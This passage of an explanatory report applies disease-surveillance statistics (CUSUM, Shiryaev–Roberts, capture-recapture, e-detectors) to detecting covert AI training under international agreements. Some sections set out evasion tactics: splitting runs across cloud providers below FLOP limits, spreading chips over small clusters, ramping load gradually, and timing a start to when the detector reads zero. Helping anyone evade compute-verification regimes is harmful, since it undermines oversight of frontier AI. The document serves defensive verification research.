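Filling in any cell of the table requires a case definition, the rule that decides which events count. Health agencies define a case by symptoms, laboratory results, and the people, places and times involved, often with degrees of certainty such as suspected, probable and confirmed. German and colleagues recommend using an established definition where there is one, because it makes it possible to compare data from different sources.

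New York's results depend heavily on the definition of a case. Besides the 138 local alarms, the software raised 98 citywide ones, 73 of them during the annual waves of norovirus and rotavirus. The predictive value of the citywide alarms would be about 75% if a seasonal wave counts as a case, but near zero if only a local outbreak that officials could still contain counts.

Verification researchers have proposed several definitions of a violation, each with gaps an operator could exploit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers unauthorised training, for instance above a FLOP threshold, and unauthorised data centres. MIRI's draft treaty also uses the amount of hardware in one place.

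An operator can evade a FLOP threshold by splitting a training run. RAND, an American research organisation, found in June 2025 that cloud providers may be unable to detect training if they monitor only against FLOP thresholds. Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP and an operator wants to train a model with twice that. The operator could divide the run into three jobs of about 19 days each on 10,000 H100s, renting from a different provider each time and continuing from the saved weights. Each provider would see a job a third below the limit, so the sensitivity to this violation would be zero even though every sensor worked.

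Seferis and Fist, who call such tactics "compute structuring", are more optimistic about detecting them. They develop a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe, and conclude that it detects a range of evasion scenarios efficiently, although future changes in AI workloads could undermine it. This is consistent with RAND's warning, which concerns providers that check only the threshold. But in the three-provider example, somebody would have to add the jobs together, and no single provider has the data to do that.

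A hardware threshold gives an operator a reason to spread chips across many small clusters. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 16 H100s for an unregistered cluster, so an operator could link 625 clusters of that size without registering any of them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls the draft thorough but says it did not deal sufficiently with the threat of illicit distributed training.

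Degrees of certainty would help with violations too. Inspectors could call a violation suspected when one channel raises an alarm, probable when a second, independent channel supports it (such as chip purchase records that match the electricity load), and confirmed when logs, seized weights or a visit establish that a prohibited run took place. The converted warehouse in the invented case would have been a suspected violation from 9 November and a confirmed one from 20 December. An inspectorate that counted probable violations as real would report a higher predictive value than one that counted only confirmed ones, even with identical sensors.

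### Coverage sets a ceiling

A monitor can't detect anything at a site it doesn't watch. If violations are spread evenly across sites, its overall sensitivity is the share of sites it watches multiplied by its sensitivity at those sites.

One of New York's missed outbreaks made 150 children at a primary school ill. Sixty-five went to the same emergency room, but that hospital wasn't connected to the system. A doctor there reported the outbreak by ordinary means the same day. When the department later ran the hospital's records through its software, six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postcode, against an expected 0.2, triggered an alarm. Balter and colleagues doubt anyone would have followed it up, because clusters of that size were not unusual. Connecting the hospital would have raised the upper limit on the system's sensitivity, but might not have led to detection.

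For AI data centres, the best public measure of coverage comes from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database held 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If inspectors monitored every site in the database with a sensitivity of 90%, and violations were spread across the world's AI chips in proportion to capacity, overall sensitivity would be about 41%. Across the interval for coverage, it would range from 27% to 71%.

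Even that figure is probably too high for covert training. The database covers mostly American sites, and Epoch AI prioritises the largest. It expects to miss obscure sites that no news story, rumour or other database mentions, and notes that many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. The invented warehouse draws at most 16 MW. An operator planning a violation would also choose a site that nobody has listed, so the chance that the database includes it is lower than the database's share of the world's chips.

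The denominator of the 46% is also uncertain, because Epoch AI compares its sites with the total in its own database of chip sales. Chips missing from both databases don't lower the estimated coverage. A treaty that required every operator to declare its data centres would presumably achieve much higher coverage of honest operators, but its coverage of dishonest ones would still be unknown.

### Estimating what nobody has found

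Capture-recapture is a way to estimate that unknown part. Ecologists developed it for counting animals, and both sets of CDC guidelines mention it as a way to assess sensitivity. It needs two lists of the same kind of thing, compiled independently. If list 1 has $n_1$ entries, list 2 has $n_2$, and $m$ entries appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose analysts of grid data find 60 undeclared data centres, analysts of chip sales find 40, and 24 sites are on both lists. The grid analysts found 24 of the 40 sites on the other list, or 60%. If the lists are independent, the grid analysts should also have found about 60% of all undeclared sites. Since they found 60, the total is about 100. The two teams have found 76 between them, so about 24 remain undetected.

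Buehler and colleagues specify that the two sources must be independent, which would be difficult to achieve with hidden data centres because big sites are easier to find by almost any method. Suppose there are 100 undeclared sites, 50 large and 50 small, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given large site and a 10% chance of finding any given small one. On average, each team finds 50 sites, 41 of which the other team also finds. The formula gives $50 \times 50 / 41 \approx 61$ sites in total. The teams have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that only two remain, when there are actually 41 left, nearly all of them small.

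Separate estimates for large and small sites would fix this in principle, but each team would find only about five small sites, and the expected number found by both teams is 0.5. The formula gives an estimate of 25 small sites if both teams find one of the same sites, and no estimate if they find none in common.

Shared sources have the same effect. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. It also finds some by chance. While looking for a Meta data centre in satellite images, its researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A rival list built from the same news reports would overlap heavily with Epoch AI's, so the formula would make both lists look nearly complete.

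Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. An operator who smuggles chips may still use the public grid, while one who buys chips openly may generate power on site. Each would appear on only one list, so the overlap would be too small. False entries also raise the estimate. If the grid team's list included 20 ordinary factories, bringing it to 80 entries, the estimate in the first example would rise from 100 to 133. Analysts should therefore confirm each site before counting it. The method suits data centres better than training runs, because if one run a year broke the agreement's rules, it would take decades for the lists to overlap enough to measure.

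### Why most alarms would be false

Even a sensitive monitor with few false alarms per site can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because violations are so rare. Suppose inspectors monitor $N = 1{,}000$ facilities, and each gives $f = 0.1$ false alarms a year, or one every ten years. (Statisticians call the average time before a false alarm the average run length.) Suppose also that there is $V = 1$ real violation a year and the monitor detects it with probability $p = 0.9$. Then:

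$$\text{predictive value positive} = \frac{pV}{pV + Nf} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

Inspectors would investigate about 112 alarms for every real violation they detected. These numbers are invented for the sake of the calculation, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
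| Monitor detects every violation | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Ten violations a year | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| False alarms cut to a tenth | 10 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| False alarms cut to a hundredth | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |

Even perfect sensitivity would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Inspectors would need a monitor that gave only about one false alarm per facility every 1,100 years to get that share to half.

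Public health officials have faced the same problem. Buehler and colleagues expect the predictive value of surveillance for bioterrorism to stay "near zero" as long as attacks are extremely unlikely. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that scanned emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. Before its designers added another filter, the system raised 85 alarms, about five a month, and all were false. At 95% confidence, 85 false alarms in a row are compatible with a predictive value of up to about 3.5%, so the monitor in the invented example could easily produce a record just as bad.

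A monitor with a low predictive value can still be useful. If monitoring deters operators and violations fall from one a year to one a decade, the predictive value in the starting case drops to 0.09%, even though the policy is working better. The absence of an alarm also provides some reassurance, which Buehler and colleagues want evaluators to assess with the predictive value negative, $D/(C+D)$. In the starting case, the chance that a given facility committed a violation during the year is one in 1,000. If its monitor raises no alarm all year, the chance falls to about one in 9,000. Governments concerned about violations anywhere in the world would be less reassured, because the monitors would still miss one violation every ten years on average.

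A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone visits a site. If it dismissed 95% of false alarms and kept 95% of true alarms, five false alarms a year would remain, and the predictive value would rise to about 15%. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85.5%, and the check would take time. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because a factory whose steady electricity load causes a false alarm in one power-based test will probably cause one in another.

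### What false alarms cost

The direct cost of syndromic surveillance can be modest. New York estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year to run, including routine follow-up of alarms, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Serious investigations took much more effort. After a citywide alarm in February 2004, the city sent five clinics specimen kits for 20 children, got specimens back from ten of the children, and received the virus results about six weeks after the investigation began. The likely cause, norovirus, was already circulating in the city.

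More sensitive analysis would have meant more alarms to handle. Balter and colleagues found that the school outbreak would have produced stronger alarms if the software had analysed school-age children separately. But when they simulated daily analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, the software generated 296 alarms a year in addition to the existing analyses' total of about 86.

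Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to alarms. New York's staff often waited a day on a doubtful alarm, which lost some of the speed that was the system's main purpose. An article in Issues in Science and Technology warns that too many false alarms desensitise responders to real events. Buehler and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a department ever ignored a real outbreak out of complacency.

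*Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* found that Canadian health units serving fewer than 150,000 people had limited resources for responding to alerts. In England, a central team assesses every alert first and passes on only those that meet set criteria. An international inspectorate could do the same, so that a country with two data centres and no specialists wouldn't have to investigate every alarm itself.

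The worst outcome between states would be a false accusation. A country with 400 of the 1,000 facilities would face about 40 false alarms a year. If investigators wrongly upheld one in a hundred, they would falsely accuse the country about once every two and a half years. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on how governments would react comes from theory. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* models the decision to join an agreement separately from the decision to obey it. Heavier fines deter cheating but may discourage participation, although an honest government has little to fear from them unless it expects inspectors to make mistakes. Fewer false sanctions encourage both participation and obedience.

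The same piece takes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. They verified this through notifications, technical monitoring, agreed procedures for destroying them, and on-site inspections. If an AI agreement scheduled regular visits to every large data centre, inspectors could look into an alarm during the next visit without accusing anybody. With visits every three months, though, an alarm would go unchecked for six weeks on average, longer than the whole 29-day run on 10,000 H100s.

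## Sequential change-point detection

The calculations of predictive value took each facility's false-alarm rate as given, but in practice an inspectorate sets that rate when it decides how strong the evidence must be before its software raises an alarm. A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detection. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off, and in simple cases it gives the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm rate. None of its theorems is about data centres, so the examples below apply them to invented readings.

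### The problem

Suppose a factory's meter records its electricity use once a day, and someone may at some point start training on a small cluster hidden inside. Express each reading $X$ as the number of standard deviations above or below the factory's normal use. Up to an unknown day $\nu$ the readings follow one probability distribution, $f_0$, and afterwards they follow another, $f_1$:

$$X_1, \dots, X_\nu \sim f_0 \qquad\qquad X_{\nu+1}, X_{\nu+2}, \dots \sim f_1$$

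An alarm rule takes the readings one at a time and stops at a time $T$, which can depend only on the readings so far. If $T \le \nu$, the alarm is false. Otherwise, the detection delay is $T - \nu$. In the running example, $f_0$ is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training raises the mean to 1. A single reading is not enough to reliably detect that shift, because the reading is 1 or higher on about one in six days without training.

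A fixed-sample test collects a set number of readings and then gives one verdict, as the power detector of Kimpson and colleagues does with a five-minute or day-long recording. The best test of this kind compares the likelihood ratio, $f_1/f_0$, with a threshold, but it provides no natural rule for when to stop collecting readings.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after each reading and stops as soon as the total is high enough to accept $f_1$ or low enough to accept $f_0$. When the readings are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average. But Wald's test assumes that every reading comes from the same distribution, and a monitored factory may behave normally for years before anything changes. In the running example, the total falls by an average of half a point per ordinary day.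 If inspectors kept adding for 200 ordinary days, the total would be about −100, and training would have to continue for another 200 days to bring it back to zero.

### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, uses the same log-likelihood ratio:

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when a reading fits $f_1$ better and negative when it fits $f_0$ better. For a Gaussian shift of $d$ standard deviations, it equals $dx - d^2/2$, which is $x - 0.5$ in the running example.

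If inspectors knew that training started after day $k$, they could add up the ratios from day $k+1$ onwards. They don't know $k$, so CUSUM uses whichever starting day fits the readings best:

$$S_t = \max_{0 \le k \le t} \; \sum_{i=k+1}^{t} \ell(x_i)$$

Nobody has to recalculate all these sums every day. A new reading adds the same amount to the total for every earlier starting day, so the best of them stays the best. If even that total falls below zero, the best explanation is that training hasn't started yet, which scores exactly zero. The whole calculation therefore reduces to one line, with $S_0 = 0$ and an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$:

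$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\big)$$

The table shows it applied to ten invented readings, with training starting after day 5 and $h = 3$. The last column shows the results of an alternative method, Shiryaev–Roberts.

| Day | Reading $x_t$ | $\ell(x_t) = x_t - 0.5$ | CUSUM $S_t$ | Shiryaev–Roberts $R_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
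| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | **3.2** | 86.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 130.8 |

The high reading on day 3 raises CUSUM to 0.9, and two ordinary days bring it back to zero. After training starts, CUSUM climbs with only one small drop and crosses the threshold on day 9, a delay of four days. The alarm comes from several moderately high readings close together, none of them extraordinary.

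Four days is slightly lucky. For Gaussian readings, an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985 gives the average time CUSUM takes to reach its threshold from zero:

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average daily change in the running total before any reset, −0.5 on ordinary days and +0.5 during training. With $h = 3$, the formula predicts a false alarm about every 119 days and an average delay of 6.4 days. The CUSUM averages below come from the same formula unless otherwise noted.

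A single run can easily make a detector look better or worse than it is. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots an example in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay is much shorter than the average of about 250 given by Siegmund's approximation, rescaled to a shift this small.

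### Shewhart charts, EWMA and Shiryaev–Roberts

The simplest alternative to CUSUM is an older method, the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factory quality control in the 1920s. It raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit. In the example, the limit would have to be about 2.4 to match CUSUM's 119 days between false alarms, and none of the ten readings reaches it.

The gap widens when false alarms must be rarer. For one false alarm every ten years (3,650 daily readings), a Shewhart chart needs a limit of 3.46 standard deviations. During training, readings would exceed that limit on only 0.7% of days, so the average delay would be about 142 days. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate has a threshold of 6.35 and takes about 13 days. The Shewhart chart is faster when the readings suddenly jump by four standard deviations. It then takes 1.4 days on average, while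 a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 2.3, because a single reading rarely raises the CUSUM to its threshold. As Xie and colleagues note, the Shewhart chart is the best rule for maximising the chance of an alarm on the first reading after the change.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lies between the two. It updates an average $Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the newest reading, and raises an alarm when $Z_t$ is too high. With $\lambda = 1$ it is a Shewhart chart, and smaller values give earlier readings more weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the average in the example rises from 0.02 on day 5 to 0.83 on day 10, about 2.5 times its own usual standard deviation. Unlike CUSUM, an EWMA has no floor at zero, so a run of unusually low readings just before training starts will delay the alarm.

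The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the closest relative of CUSUM. Where CUSUM takes the best starting day, Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

With a threshold of 100, it would raise the alarm on day 10 in the example. The two methods usually perform similarly. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) summarises a numerical comparison in which CUSUM was faster when the change came soon after monitoring began and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when it came late.

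### Measures of false alarms and delay

To say that one detector is better than another, statisticians need a single number for each kind of error. For false alarms, the usual choice is the average run length, the mean time to an alarm when nothing ever changes:

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$$

The subscript means that the change never happens. With an average run length of ten years, a detector like CUSUM has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first year and a 63% chance of at least one within ten years, because its false alarms arrive at roughly random times.

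Delay is harder to summarize in a single number because it depends on when the change happens and on the readings at the time. Gary Lorden, Moshe Pollak and Albert Shiryaev each dealt with this problem differently.

Lorden's measure is the most pessimistic. It takes the average delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible readings before it:

$$\sup_{\nu} \; \operatorname{ess\,sup} \; \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_\nu\big]$$

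For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero, as happened on day 5 in the example. If training had started after day 3 instead, when the total was 0.9, the detector would have had a head start of about two days.

Pollak's measure also takes the worst change point, but averages over the histories in which the detector has not yet raised an alarm:

$$\sup_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[T-\nu \mid T > \nu\big]$$

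It can never exceed Lorden's, since an average over histories is at most the worst of them. Pollak's is the natural choice for an outbreak or a machine fault, which begins regardless of what the detector shows. Covert training is different. *Sequential change detection revisited* shows that Lorden's measure is the right one when the time of the change may depend on the readings so far, and an operator can read the factory's meter too. Anyone who knew the inspectors' formula could calculate $S_t$ and wait for a day when it stood at zero. (*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) makes a mathematical point about change times, and the application to operators is an extension of it.)

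Shiryaev treated the change point as random, with a known probability of coming on any given day. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, define the two quantities to trade off as the probability that an alarm comes too early, $P(T \le \nu)$, and the average delay given that it does not, $\mathbb{E}[T - \nu \mid T > \nu]$. If the change has the same small chance $p$ of coming each day, the best rule raises an alarm when the probability that it has already happened is high enough. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, the statistic behind that rule becomes Shiryaev–Roberts, and the probability is approximately

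$$\frac{R_t}{R_t + 1/p}$$

On day 10 of the example, $R_t$ is 131. If the chance of training starting on any given day, $p$, is one in 1,000, the probability that it has started is about 12%. If inspectors expect one violation a year among 1,000 facilities, $p$ is one in 365,000, and the same readings give a probability of only about 0.04%. An inspectorate would struggle to choose between these values of $p$, because nobody has a record of past violations from which to estimate it.

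### Who proved CUSUM optimal

Page justified CUSUM by its performance but did not prove that it was the best possible rule. Lorden (1971) gave the first such proof in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showing that as false alarms become very rare, no rule with the same average run length has a worst-case delay smaller than CUSUM's by any fixed percentage.

Suppose a new one-sided test starts with each daily reading, each test has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm, and monitoring stops when any test raises an alarm. Lorden proved that this combined rule runs for at least $1/\alpha$ readings on average before a false alarm. After a change, it is at least as fast as the test that started when the change happened. CUSUM is exactly this collection of tests. With threshold $h$, each test has a false-alarm probability of at most $e^{-h}$, so setting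 $h = \log \gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$ before a false alarm. The difficult part of the argument was proving that no other rule could do better.

Fifteen years later, *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the condition that false alarms be very rare. For any average run length, CUSUM with the matching threshold has the smallest possible worst-case delay by Lorden's measure. Both results assume independent readings and full knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$.

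CUSUM is the best rule by Pollak's measure only in the limit. In 1985, Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* presented an almost optimal alternative, a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that starts from a random value instead of zero. The exact optimum for general distributions was unknown until *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterised it for every finite average run length and showed how to construct rules arbitrarily close to it. The best rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but their weights and thresholds can vary over time.

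An inspectorate would probably restart its detector after each false alarm and carry on for years. In that setting, the ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is exactly optimal if the change occurs in the distant future. *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013) adds that repeated restarting is reasonable only if a false alarm does little harm compared with a further unit of delay, a condition that an AI agreement might not meet. The condition would hold if a false alarm led to a quiet second look at the data, but it might not if the alarm led to a public accusation.

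### Delay is about log(ARL) divided by divergence

Lorden's work also yields a formula for the shortest achievable delay. When the average run length $\gamma$ is large,

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change:

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \int f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} \, dx$$

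$D$ measures how much evidence of the change a typical reading provides. If the distributions before and after the change are identical, $D$ is zero and no detector can work. CUSUM has to climb to about $\log \gamma$, and after the change it climbs by $D$ per reading on average, so detection takes about $(\log \gamma)/D$ readings. Xie and colleagues explain that the same first-order formula holds for Lorden's and Pollak's measures of delay.

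For a Gaussian shift of $d$ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is $dx - d^2/2$ and the average reading after the change is $d$, so

$$D = d \times d - \frac{d^2}{2} = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With daily readings, a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm every 3,650 days, the delay is

$$\frac{\log 3{,}650}{1/2} = \frac{8.20}{0.5} \approx 16.4 \text{ days}$$

This is longer than the 13 days that Siegmund's approximation gives for the same false-alarm rate. The simple law has a small percentage error only when $\gamma$ is enormous, and at ten years the correction is still over three days. The threshold $h = \log \gamma = 8.2$ is also stricter than necessary. It guarantees an average of at least ten years between false alarms, but the actual average is about 64 years, with a detection delay of 16.7 days. An inspectorate that used this threshold without checking the actual false-alarm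 rate would detect violations an average of nearly four days later than necessary.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only $\log 10 / 0.5$, or 4.6 days, whatever the starting point. The monitor with one violation a year among 1,000 facilities needed about 1,100 years between false alarms at each facility for half of all alarms to be real. That would raise the delay from 16.4 days to 25.8, just within the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s. Halving the size of the shift would roughly quadruple the delay, since the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

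The calculation can also start from a required delay. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) minimises the frequency of false alarms for a given delay, which suits an agreement with a fixed deadline. If inspectors in the running example required an average delay of ten days, the simple law would give one false alarm about every $e^5 \approx 148$ days.

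Nothing in the law requires a Gaussian distribution. Suppose customs officers find an irregularity in a company's chip paperwork on 1% of ordinary days and on 10% of days once it begins diverting chips. Then

$$D = 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.99} \approx 0.144$$

and the delay for one false alarm in ten years is about 57 days. In the opposite direction, for officers who want to know when the diversion has stopped, the divergence is only 0.071 and the delay is about twice as long. An irregularity is strong evidence that diversion is going on, whereas a day without one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

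### When the size of the shift is unknown

To use CUSUM, inspectors must specify $f_1$ in advance, but they won't know how many chips a hidden cluster has. Suppose they design the detector for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that. The average log-likelihood ratio during training is then $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so CUSUM has no tendency to rise and crosses the threshold only through chance fluctuations. With one false alarm in ten years, the average detection delay is about 56 days, compared with 41 days for a CUSUM designed for the smaller shift.

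The generalised likelihood ratio method estimates the size of the shift along with its starting date. For Gaussian readings with a known ordinary mean, it calculates

$$\max_{0 \le k < t} \; \frac{\big(x_{k+1} + \dots + x_t\big)^2}{2(t-k)}$$

counting only the starting dates whose readings add up to more than zero. On day 10 of the example, the best fit is a shift of 1.22 after day 5. It scores 3.72, against 3.6 for the CUSUM that assumed a shift of exactly one.

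Lorden showed that this method follows the same first-order law for every shift above a chosen minimum, as if the inspectors had known the true size. At realistic false-alarm rates, however, it needs a higher threshold, because trying many sizes makes a high score more likely by chance. The computation per reading also grows as the record gets longer. Analysts can limit it by considering only recent starting dates, but the ideal window depends on the size of the shift, which they don't know.

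The ordinary distribution may be uncertain too. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, study the case where inspectors know only that $f_0$ belongs to some family of distributions. The shortest delay is then about $\log \gamma$ divided by the divergence of $f_1$ from the nearest member of that family. For covert training, the delay would depend on how closely the hidden cluster's load resembles that of the most similar legitimate business. If the family of permitted loads includes one that looks exactly like training, the divergence is zero and inspectors cannot detect the cluster from that meter at any useful false-alarm rate.

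### Seasonal and growing backgrounds

Ordinary illness and electricity use both change with the season and over the years, so a fixed $f_0$ would soon produce false alarms. Public health agencies commonly handle this with the Farrington method, which recalculates the expected count every week.

The original version fits a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to comparable weeks in earlier years and sets a threshold at a high quantile of the predicted count. *EpiExploreR*, a web application for tracking animal diseases, uses the 95% quantile with two years of history and a three-week window. If a hospital expected 50 cases in a week, the 95% threshold under a Poisson distribution would be 62.

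Using only comparable weeks leaves the model with few data points. The revised version, Farrington Flexible, which Angela Noufaily and colleagues published in 2013, uses the rest of the year as well. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* gives its formula for the expected count $\mu_i$ in week $i$:

$$\log \mu_i = \theta + \beta t_i + \delta_{j(t_i)}$$

The constant $\theta$ sets the general level, $\beta$ the trend over time, and $\delta$ a seasonal adjustment that takes one of ten values over the year. The model is quasi-Poisson, so counts can vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. It also gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't make the next one look normal. During the COVID-19 epidemic in England, Simms, Charlett and colleagues adapted the method from weekly to daily data (*Adapting the Flexible Farrington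 Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, 2025).

Inspectors could not apply the method to electricity meters unchanged. A 95% threshold gives a false alarm in up to one week in twenty at each facility, or up to around 50 a week across 1,000 facilities. The method also tests each week separately, as a Shewhart chart does, so it could miss a small but persistent rise for a long time. One remedy is to remove the season and the trend with the regression, then run CUSUM on the residuals. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, a simulation study of 21 methods, includes detectors of this type and both versions of Farrington.

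The trend term creates a weakness that matters more for detecting training than for detecting disease. An operator who switched on a few extra chips each week could raise the load so gradually that the model would treat the increase as ordinary growth. Reducing the weight of unusual past weeks wouldn't help, because no single week would be unusual.

### Correlated readings

A factory that is busy on Monday is usually busy on Tuesday. CUSUM assumes independent readings, and ignoring this correlation can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. Suppose each day's reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps. High readings then tend to cluster, which raises the CUSUM statistic much as the start of training would. A rough calculation suggests that a threshold meant to give one false alarm in ten years would give the first in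 under three months.

The standard remedy is to compare each reading with what the previous ones predict and apply CUSUM to the difference. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) credits Tze Leung Lai with the general theory, from the 1990s. The law keeps its form, but the divergence gives way to the average evidence that each reading adds to the earlier ones. For a lasting shift of $d$ standard deviations and a day-to-day correlation of $\rho$, that average is

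$$\frac{d^2}{2} \times \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between consecutive readings triples the delay, from 16.4 days to 49. Taking readings every minute instead of every day would not cut the delay by a factor of 1,440, because consecutive readings would be so alike that most would add almost no information.

### E-values and e-detectors

All the methods described so far need a reasonably accurate model of ordinary behaviour to set their thresholds. A newer approach, based on e-values, guarantees the false-alarm rate with much weaker assumptions. E-values are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when nothing has changed.

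An e-value can be thought of as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit and bets every day that training is taking place, at odds that are fair or worse if it isn't. Without training, the gambler cannot expect to make money, however cleverly they choose when to stop. A sequence of wealth with this property is an e-process. Ville's inequality, a result from the 1930s, limits how lucky the gambler can get:

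$$P\big(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha$$

If no training is taking place, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, for example. If it does reach 20, either something unlikely has happened or the assumption of no training is wrong. Because the limit applies over all time, inspectors can check the wealth daily and the chance of a false alarm will still be at most 5%.

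A single gambler who starts on the first day of monitoring has the same problem as Wald's test, since years of ordinary readings would leave them almost bankrupt. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore bring in a new gambler with one unit every day. An e-detector $M$ is a process whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of days so far, at whatever moment $\tau$ somebody decides to stop:

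$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

If the inspectors raise an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, its value at that moment is at least $1/\alpha$, so the average time to a false alarm is also at least $1/\alpha$. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic in the earlier table is an e-detector, where $R_t$ is the combined wealth of all the gamblers. Its threshold of 100 therefore guarantees an average of at least 100 days between false alarms, without relying on Siegmund's approximation.

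These bets have the advantage of not requiring a likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assume only that no game's margin exceeds 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement is −1 or worse. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

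A meter has natural limits too, because a building can't use less than nothing or more than its connection allows. Take a site with a 20 MW connection whose ordinary expected use is no more than 8 MW, and let $x$ be the day's use as a share of the connection. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth each day by

$$1 + 2(x - 0.4)$$

A day at 6 MW multiplies a gambler's wealth by 0.8, and a day at 12 MW multiplies it by 1.4. If covert training held the load at 12 MW, the gambler who joined on the day it began would have 3,650 units after about 24 days. Inspectors don't need to know the distribution of power use before or during training. But expected ordinary use must stay at or below 8 MW given everything that has happened so far, including yesterday's reading, so they still have to account for seasons and correlations. They would have to set the limit high enough for the busiest ordinary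 week, which makes training harder to detect. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where even the ordinary level is unknown.

E-detectors also correct a flaw in average run length as a measure of false alarms. Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of raising an alarm on the first day and otherwise waits 7,299 days. Its average run length is 3,650 days, the same as for a well-behaved CUSUM, but half the facilities it monitors would have a false alarm on day one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) notes that a limit on average run length alone would admit rules that are fast only because they raise frequent alarms before the change. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors do not have this problem. With a threshold of $b$,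 the chance of a false alarm in the first $t$ days is at most $t/b$. For $b = 3{,}650$, that is at most 0.8% in the first month and 10% in the first year.

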